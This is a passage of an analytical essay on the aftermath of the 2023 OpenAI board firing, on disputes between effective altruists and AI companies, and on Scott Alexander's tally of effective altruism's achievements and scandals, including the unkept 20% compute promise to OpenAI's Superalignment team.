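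Observers disagreed about how much had survived. 80,000 Hours described the nonprofit's board as "very much alive and kicking", though almost the same people sat on the new corporation's board. Mowshowitz was far more critical in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The nonprofit had been entitled to most of the profits of a company worth well over $500 billion, and he expected it to lose much of its control as well. In return it got shares and a promise of more if the share price rose more than tenfold after fifteen years.

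The nonprofit outlived the crisis by at least two years, as an optimist would have hoped, but the directors of 2023 deserve little of the credit. The attorneys general would have had the same powers if Altman had taken over the board that November. The outside pressure on them came from Musk, a coalition of 25 charities, and Meta, a competitor that accused OpenAI of exploiting its charitable status. A California bill to ban the conversion failed when the legislature replaced its entire text with provisions about aeroplane loans, as Alexander reported in April 2025 in a passage on Scene Wiki. The firing may have helped by making OpenAI's unusual structure famous, though this is a guess.

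Alexander was unsure whether the outcome mattered much for safety. A for-profit OpenAI could raise more money and build powerful systems faster, which people worried about AI safety would dislike. But a nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars and no company to run might spend some of the money on AI safety research.

### How far the companies turned against safetyists

Alexander's pessimistic case is strongest for OpenAI itself, where safetyists lost their board seats and the team working on the control of future AI systems fell apart within six months. But it is uncertain whether the firing caused these losses. Before the firing, executives already wanted to cut the company's links to effective altruism, and a company under pressure from investors might have reduced its safety work anyway.

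The case fits Anthropic badly. Several of its founders were effective altruists, and Alexander wrote in 2023 that most members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, were too. According to his post on the buyout, investors choose two of Anthropic's five directors and the trust chooses the other three. By March 2025 the trust had shrunk to three people and was late in choosing directors, and critics pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule it. The trust's weakness is a real problem for safetyists, but nothing suggests that the events at OpenAI turned Anthropic against them.

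Not every later fight between AI companies and safety campaigners was a result of the firing. A company has a financial reason to oppose a law that might delay its products, whatever it thinks of Toner and McCauley. The firing probably made it easier for executives to present safetyists as reckless, but it is much harder to establish how much this changed what the companies did.

### The argument with Rob Bensinger

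In spring 2026 Alexander was still defending the alliance between safetyists and AI companies, this time against a fellow safetyist, Rob Bensinger. Bensinger had worked for 13 years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligent AI for decades. When someone on X asked what effective altruists had done wrong on AI risk, Bensinger answered that they had supplied early money and talent to two of the leading AI companies. He also accused them of choosing their words for political advantage instead of telling the public plainly how frightened they were.

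Alexander replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, who had held OpenAI's board seat before Toner, had publicly put the chance of disaster at 50%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and wished for five or ten more years. Alexander thought MIRI itself had done more harm, by getting Altman and Musk interested in AI and introducing DeepMind to its funders. He supported, in theory, MIRI's campaign for a pause, but he accused MIRI of sabotaging everyone else's strategies and said he felt "like a chump" for cooperating.

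Alexander again argued mainly from a counterfactual. If people like Bensinger had got their way, he wrote, Anthropic would not exist and no safety-minded people would have joined the AI labs. OpenAI, Meta and Musk's xAI would be racing each other with no serious work on alignment. The world would have gained a couple of years, but people would have been no more aware of the danger during that time. He had been less confident about Anthropic in 2022, when he joked that its turn towards building something terrible was "probably only a matter of time".

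Bensinger answered that he wasn't trying to throw effective altruism under a bus, and that its overall effect on AI risk was probably positive, though he was very unsure. He objected to the usual tone of Anthropic's public statements, arguing that a frank number in an interview does little good if the company's most visible messages are cheerful and reassuring. He thought Alexander was giving Amodei credit for being more candid than an ordinary executive, when someone building a technology that might kill everyone should meet a far higher standard. He denied that MIRI had sped up AI development by much, if at all, and could not see how criticising Anthropic sabotaged its safety research.

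Another participant in the discussion thought Bensinger had badly misrepresented the people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, though parts of the description fit Anthropic's leaders. He also thought Alexander blamed MIRI too much, since most of the people Amodei needed to persuade had never heard of it.

Bensinger also discussed the origins of the 2023 crisis in his reply. He wrote that MIRI had privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, and that people had told MIRI it was crucial to support Altman and Musk because the head of DeepMind was untrustworthy. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose founders talked openly about extinction, and it was short of cash, so effective altruists had a chance to buy seats on its board. Bensinger called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI "a disaster". He thought the people who made it could not tell a lab that was "marginally better" than its rivals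 from one that was good enough to succeed, and he feared they were making the same mistake with Anthropic.

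## Whether effective altruism should be judged by its scandals

Rob Bensinger was weighing effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk. In the defence essay, Alexander had done a similar sum for everything the movement did. His Astral Codex Ten argument has three stated premises:

1. Effective altruists have done a very large amount of good, including saving about 200,000 lives.
2. Their two scandals, FTX and the OpenAI firing, are "comparatively minor".
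3. People pay attention to whatever is in the news, however few lives it affects, so they notice effective altruists only when something goes wrong.

Alexander concluded that people who see only a string of scandals in effective altruism are "morally insane". His argument depends on the unstated assumption that the fair way to judge a movement is to add up everything it has done. A day later, he had doubts about that assumption.

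The claim about attention is the easiest to accept. Alexander noted that in a year of commentary on FTX, nobody had accused the critics of downplaying the 200,000 lives. This explains how the public could be wrong about the movement, but it doesn't show that the public is wrong. People also had good reasons to care about who controlled OpenAI.

### How Alexander counted the lives

Alexander based his figure of 200,000 lives saved on the work of two malaria charities. The Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, reported preventing 185,000 deaths, and he found that number credible because of GiveWell's evaluation. About $90 million of the foundation's $100 million a year came through GiveWell, so he credited the whole total to effective altruism. Malaria Consortium prevents a death for about $5,000, by GiveWell's estimate. Alexander put effective altruists' donations to it at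 $100 million a year for several years, which would save 20,000 lives a year. Three such years would bring the combined total to 245,000, so 200,000 is a cautious estimate.

Alexander checked the figure for lives saved against malaria deaths worldwide, which fell from about 1,000,000 a year in 2000 to 600,000 in 2015. He estimated that the movement's best year accounted for about a tenth of the drop. This shows only that the scale is plausible. The comparison stops in 2015, and by his own account most of the lives were saved more recently.

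Alexander then switched to a yearly figure. He divided the money GiveWell had directed in the previous year by the cost of saving a life and got about 50,000 lives, which at $5,000 each implies $250 million. He compared this with American deaths of about 20,000 a year from gun violence, 8,000 from melanoma and 13,000 from AIDS, plus the 3,000 people who died on 9/11, for a total of 44,000. He wrote that effective altruists had ended gun violence, cured AIDS and melanoma and prevented another 9/11, then acknowledged that he meant they had saved as many people as doing those things would have.

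The addition is correct, and the comparison may even understate the benefit, since malaria mostly kills small children and melanoma mostly kills older adults. But Alexander's total measures what the movement paid for, which is probably more than the difference it made. A forum user called titotal pointed out that without effective altruism many of the same people would still have given to charity, and that a movement devoted purely to proven global health work might have saved even more lives. Nobody has estimated either effect, so Alexander had no figure to subtract.

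### The sentence Alexander took back

Alexander called the scandals minor and wrote that they might not outweigh the good of saving even a single person. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI, called the second claim "silly" on 1 December 2023, in a comment under the Astral Codex Ten essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought ordinary estimates of the value of a life were enough to refute it, given what FTX had cost. He later added a note that Alexander had admitted a mistake, which addressed some of the criticism.

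The admission, dated 4 December 2023, is number 57 on Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, a running list of the blog's serious errors. "I regret this sentence and no longer stand by it," Alexander wrote, explaining that a friend had convinced him it was "an unfair exaggeration". He wrote that destroying $5 billion to $10 billion is "pretty bad" by all accepted exchange rates between money and lives, and that fraud does further harm by damaging trust between people.

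How much he had to concede depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. American regulators use roughly $10 million, which would make the FTX losses equivalent to 500 to 1,000 deaths, far more than one and far fewer than 200,000. At GiveWell's figure of $5,000 to save a life, the same money could have saved one to two million people, and FTX would outweigh all the malaria deaths Alexander credits the movement with preventing. But GiveWell's figure makes sense here only if the money would otherwise have gone to bed nets, and few of FTX's customers planned to spend it that way. His broader claim about FTX therefore probably still holds after the correction.

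Alexander's stated reasons for withdrawing the sentence all concern FTX. The original sentence also covered the OpenAI firing, and he never said how he would weigh the firing against the good effective altruism has done.

### Lives saved and the risk of extinction

Lifland did offer one. Saving 200,000 lives means saving 0.0025% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore value it about as much as cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000. For someone who also cares about future generations, a much smaller cut would be equivalent, about one chance in four million if future people together count a hundred times as much as present ones.

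Lifland thought the firing had arguably changed the risk by more than 0.0025%, though he could not say whether the risk had gone up or down. If he was right, the resulting harm or benefit could outweigh the good done by all the malaria work.

This matters because many leading effective altruists reason that way. Lifland cited a 2019 survey in which the movement's leaders wanted 54% of its resources to go to long-term causes and 24% to short-term ones. In a 2023 survey of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, 23 of 30 thought the existential risk from AI should be a top priority, though only 13 called it the biggest issue facing humanity.

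Ben West, another forum user, replied that he read the essay as an argument to sceptical journalists that effective altruism does well even when judged by their own assumptions and style of reasoning. He thought such readers would have stopped reading at the first mention of a 0.0025% change in extinction risk. West agreed that a short caveat for other readers would have helped.

Lifland mostly accepted this but was still uneasy. He wrote that the title presented the essay as a defence of effective altruism in general, not from one point of view, and that people who cared most about the long-term future were sharing it without caveat. He compared it to making a libertarian case for a movement with few libertarians in it. He thought it fair to restate the movement's real reasons in libertarian terms, but not to invent reasons its leaders would reject, and he placed Alexander between the two,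 too close to the second. He thought effective altruism had more likely than not done good, but that the essay didn't establish this.

West's defence works for the malaria figures but not for the whole essay, because Alexander also says there that he believes in a serious risk of extinction from AI and is as proud of the movement's AI work as of its bed nets. Anyone who shares that belief has to compare the firing with the AI achievements, and how much it matters relative to them is unknown.

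### What Alexander counted as achievements in AI

Two of the essay's eleven entries on AI are technical. Alexander credits effective altruists with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. The original paper came from OpenAI's safety team, and at least two of its six authors identified as effective altruists. He also lists a later version of the technique in which an AI does the rating, and early work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

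Most of the other entries concern influence. Effective altruists founded the field of AI safety and won over famous scientists and executives. They got the big companies to have their models tested for dangerous behaviour before release, helped found Anthropic, and helped persuade OpenAI to set aside resources for controlling superintelligence. Alexander gives them some credit for the Biden administration's measures on AI ("probably, I have no secret knowledge") and for the British government's AI taskforce. He also includes Politico's accusation that they had taken over Washington. The last entry is the opinion poll.

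The list also includes the two seats on OpenAI's board. A few paragraphs later, Alexander counted the board's decision as one of the movement's two embarrassments, and Lifland wrote that he was confused to find it in both places. Getting the seats may have been an achievement even if using them badly was a mistake. But a board seat is valuable only for what its holder does with it, and the most important thing these two directors did was the firing, which Alexander himself counted among the movement's "screwups". He joked that the movement might "somehow" still have seats, referring to D'Angelo and Larry Summers. Summers had professed a belief in effective altruism but did not seem worried about AI.

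Lifland pointed out that people in AI safety disagree about whether RLHF and Anthropic have been good for the world. RLHF helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT sped up the race that AI safety advocates fear. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten compared this to a Greek tragedy in which the hero brings about the fate he is trying to escape. Another reader answered that Alexander was only showing how large the movement's effect had been, "even if you disagree with the sign". That reply supports citing RLHF and Anthropic as evidence of the movement's importance, but an essay about how much good the movement has done also needs to show that their effects were good.

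The user titotal objected mainly that Alexander counted small benefits but left out harms of similar or greater size. Alexander includes a few hundred donated kidneys, a figure he calls "a wild guess", and a revival of interest in forecasting. He leaves out effective altruism's help in getting OpenAI started, as well as scandals over sexual harassment and the alleged abuse of power in organisations close to the movement. Another user defended leaving out the internal scandals because they were many orders of magnitude smaller than malaria or extinction. A third user noted that the same is true of a few hundred kidneys. titotal thought the movement had done good overall, and would have accepted a list of only the largest benefits and harms, or an essay that said at the start that it was one-sided.

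The most serious omission is OpenAI's origins, and it cannot be excused as minor. Alexander includes a footnote on Open Philanthropy's early support only to explain the board seat.

Forum users also argued about whether the AI entries showed that the world was safer or only that the movement had more power. One complained that Alexander was largely listing positions of power. Another counted only three such entries among the eleven: OpenAI's board, Anthropic and the influence in Washington. The first user counted eight, adding the founding of the field, the safety tests, OpenAI's promise of resources, and the two governments' initiatives.

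Part of the dispute was about words. The defender argued that saying someone founded a field, like saying Marx founded communism, describes what the person created rather than a position they hold. His opponent replied that anyone who feared effective altruism might turn out like communism would list such entries among the worries.

### The promise of 20%

The entry about OpenAI's resources is a good test of that dispute because its outcome is known. Alexander wrote that effective altruists had helped convince OpenAI to dedicate "20% of company resources" to the Superalignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) had promised only "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models, so the promise did not cover staff or money in general. It also counted only the compute OpenAI had secured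 by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. A New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

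One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all the rest in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, the small early share did not break the promise. But the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of its creation. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In his final post, quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2024), he told OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

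OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm so that they would not be isolated, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. That explanation has some basis, since the original announcement had said that many teams would contribute. Altman and Greg Brockman also defended a greater emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building. But Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. OpenAI also did not answer Kahn's questions about the missing compute.

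Alexander could not have known any of this in November 2023, when the promise was less than five months old, but he was wrong to count a promise as an accomplishment. The team produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas. The user who counted eight positions of power was right about this entry. Effective altruists had gained influence over a company's plans, which the company later changed.

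Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties grew after the firing, and his sources also said Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. One source disagreed, saying the compute shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, one of the movement's embarrassments helped destroy one of its listed achievements, and Alexander misses this connection by weighing the two separately.

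### DeBoer's "shell game"

Freddie deBoer would not count the bed nets in effective altruism's favor. He argued that everyone who gives to charity wants to do as much good as possible, so the movement deserves no special credit for an "utterly banal set of goals". That leaves the ideas only effective altruists believe, such as their fears about AI or the proposal to drive predators to extinction for the sake of their prey, and deBoer thought those ideas were bad.

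Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that any movement looks bad once its critics set aside everything people agree with, and that few people act on the goals deBoer called banal. He informally defined an effective altruist as someone who gives away a fixed share of income or works in a charitable field, thinks hard about which causes matter most, preferably with some arithmetic, and then follows through. He guessed that fewer than one person in ten gives or works this way, and that fewer than one in ten of those thinks hard about which causes matter most. When people told him they hated the focus on AI and preferred mosquito nets, he asked whether they were donating to mosquito nets, and they almost never were.

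Alexander compared effective altruism to Alcoholics Anonymous. Plenty of alcoholics want to stop drinking, but those who join get a structure that makes stopping easier. Alexander needed the structure himself, because every year he planned to research neglected charities, and most years he remembered the plan on 27 December and gave to GiveWell's top choice.

The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but the malaria figures support Alexander. DeBoer may be right that the goal is ordinary, but giving money toward it was unusual. The Against Malaria Foundation would not have depended on GiveWell for about nine tenths of its money if everyone already backed effective charity.

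Alexander also refused to separate effective altruism's bed nets from its worries about AI. In the defence essay he compared the movement to the Democratic Party, which doesn't use gun control or abortion rights as a trick to win support for the other, but supports both because the same people tend to hold both views. Similarly, he thought people who work out logically which causes matter most arrive at both malaria and AI risk, whether or not either is popular.

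That explains why the same people care about both causes, but it does not make them equally reliable on both. A charity can count nets and estimate the deaths they prevent, and donors can move their money if the results disappoint, but nobody can measure whether AI safety work has prevented an extinction. One reader liked the nets because their good was easy to confirm, and asked why people who thought they could avert distant crises had not handled "the boardroom coup" better. The coup is an unfair test of a whole field of research, but few other public tests were available.

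### What a little more support would do

While answering deBoer, Alexander considered whether he was being "a giant hypocrite". He regarded "wokeness" as a modern intensification of anti-racism, which had freed the slaves and ended segregation, greater achievements than any by effective altruists. Yet he and others mostly criticised wokeness for much smaller failures, such as academics losing their jobs unfairly. He asked why anti-racism shouldn't get credit for its great successes if effective altruism did.

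He considered having no opinion of movements and judging each policy separately. He called this "correct and virtuous" but thought it missed something, because big movements cause most change and people have to decide which ones to support. So he proposed asking what a movement would do with one more unit of power. Someone can admire the abolition of slavery and still think more power for today's anti-racists would only mean more unfair dismissals.

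This test is better than the one in the defence essay, and harder for effective altruism to pass. It counts the 200,000 lives saved only as evidence of what more support would achieve. They are good evidence in the case of malaria, where Alexander wrote that an extra bed net did almost as much good in 2023 as in 2013 because the need was still enormous. He thought an extra AI safety researcher was worth less than in 2013 but still valuable, because the world had only a few hundred, or perhaps a thousand.

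But funding bed nets and researchers is different from holding power over a company. The closest evidence of how effective altruists use that kind of power is the weekend when directors with ties to the movement helped remove OpenAI's chief executive but could not keep him out. The firing matters little when counting the lives the movement has saved, but it matters much more when deciding whether effective altruists should have another such board seat.

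Alexander did not apply his test that far. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what another unit of power for effective altruism would mean, though he would probably support it. He added that the answer might depend on whether the support brought in new people or made existing believers more intense. He made a weaker recommendation instead, that people who want to do more good should consider using the movement's tools. A reader can follow that advice by giving to GiveWell's charities, for example, without taking a view on OpenAI's board.

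Scandals are also an uncertain guide to what a movement should do differently. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, Alexander wrote that after FTX, people urged effective altruists to call out deceptive executives quickly, value strong boards, and say nothing in a crisis until a good lawyer approved. In November 2023, OpenAI's strong board fired a chief executive it considered deceptive, then said almost nothing in public.
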